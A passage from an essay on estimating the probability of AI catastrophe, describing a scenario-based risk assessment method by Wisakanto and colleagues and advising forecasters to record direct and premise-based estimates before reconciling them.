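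Their assessors split each scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it. A simple scenario has three steps: the AI system has a dangerous capability, someone misuses it, and the misuse causes harm. Assessors multiply the three probabilities, as Carlsmith did, but put the result in a broad band instead of stating an exact figure. The top band covers odds from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 10, so it would include the 15% from the earlier example but not the 5%.

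Wisakanto and colleagues have several ways of looking for missing routes. Assessors work through a classification of the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. They trace scenarios forwards from the system to the harm, and backwards from the harm to its possible causes. More thorough assessments also consider pairs of features, since knowledge of computer security may be much more dangerous in a system that has privileged access to a network. The classification is not meant to be complete, so assessors have to add hazards they identify themselves.

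Assessors handle dependence by using conditional probabilities within a scenario and considering whether one failure would spread to other systems built the same way. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks for groups of related scenarios, since several scenarios in a network can have a common cause. This is close to Carlsmith's advice to turn a common cause into a premise, though assessors would still have to supply the probabilities.

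The final report gives each scenario a risk level based on its severity and likelihood. Its headline figure is the highest of these levels, not an overall probability of catastrophe, so ten scenarios that each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe would get the same headline figure as one such scenario. On the other hand, when assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the method keeps the highest of their estimates to avoid understating the risk. This may be sensible for a company deciding whether to release a system, but it makes the result a poor substitute for either a direct estimate or a product of premise probabilities.

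When Wisakanto and colleagues described the method, it was an early version of a spreadsheet in its first round of user testing. They report that experts in other high-risk fields liked how it splits up scenarios and records uncertainty, but this is not evidence that its estimates are accurate. Its most transferable feature may be that assessors have to write down their evidence, their assumptions and how much the answer would change if an assumption were wrong. Members of a team also make their estimates independently before comparing them.

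### Recording both figures before comparing them

People can easily use reconciliation to justify a total they already believe. The probabilities of six premises can multiply to 15% in many ways, and someone attached to that figure can usually find a set that looks reasonable. If she instead weights the two estimates and chooses the weights after seeing the gap, she can present any figure between 5% and 15% as a compromise.

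She can guard against this by writing down both figures, with her reasons and a range for every probability, before she multiplies anything. The ranges then set the weights in advance. If she later changes a premise's probability, she should give a reason unrelated to the total, such as a kind of warning sign she had overlooked, and publish the old figure next to the new one. Readers could then tell whether she had learned something about the premise or had only adjusted it to bring the two estimates closer together.

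Recording a direct estimate first may influence the probabilities a forecaster then gives the premises. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) recommends the opposite order for business decisions such as whether to buy another company. People agree on a list of things to assess, assess each one separately, and form an overall judgment only at the end, to keep an early impression of the whole from influencing their view of the parts. Because the overall judgment is not a calculated score, it can include considerations that were missing from the list.

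Kahneman used a similar order in the 1950s, when he designed interviews for recruits to the Israeli army. Interviewers scored six traits one at a time, then closed their eyes and rated how good a soldier the recruit would be. By his later account, this final rating predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six scores. However, this order did worst in Cornelius and Lyness's study of job ratings. The army could also check its ratings against recruits' later performance, which nobody judging AI catastrophe can do.

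A group can have half its members start with the direct estimate and half with the premises, so it doesn't have to choose one order. One person working alone could make a direct estimate, wait a few weeks before turning to the premises, and make a final overall judgment after seeing the product of their probabilities. All three figures should stay in the record. If she started at 15%, got a product of 5% and ended at 12%, other people can ask what the premises left out that explains the seven-point difference between the product and her final estimate.
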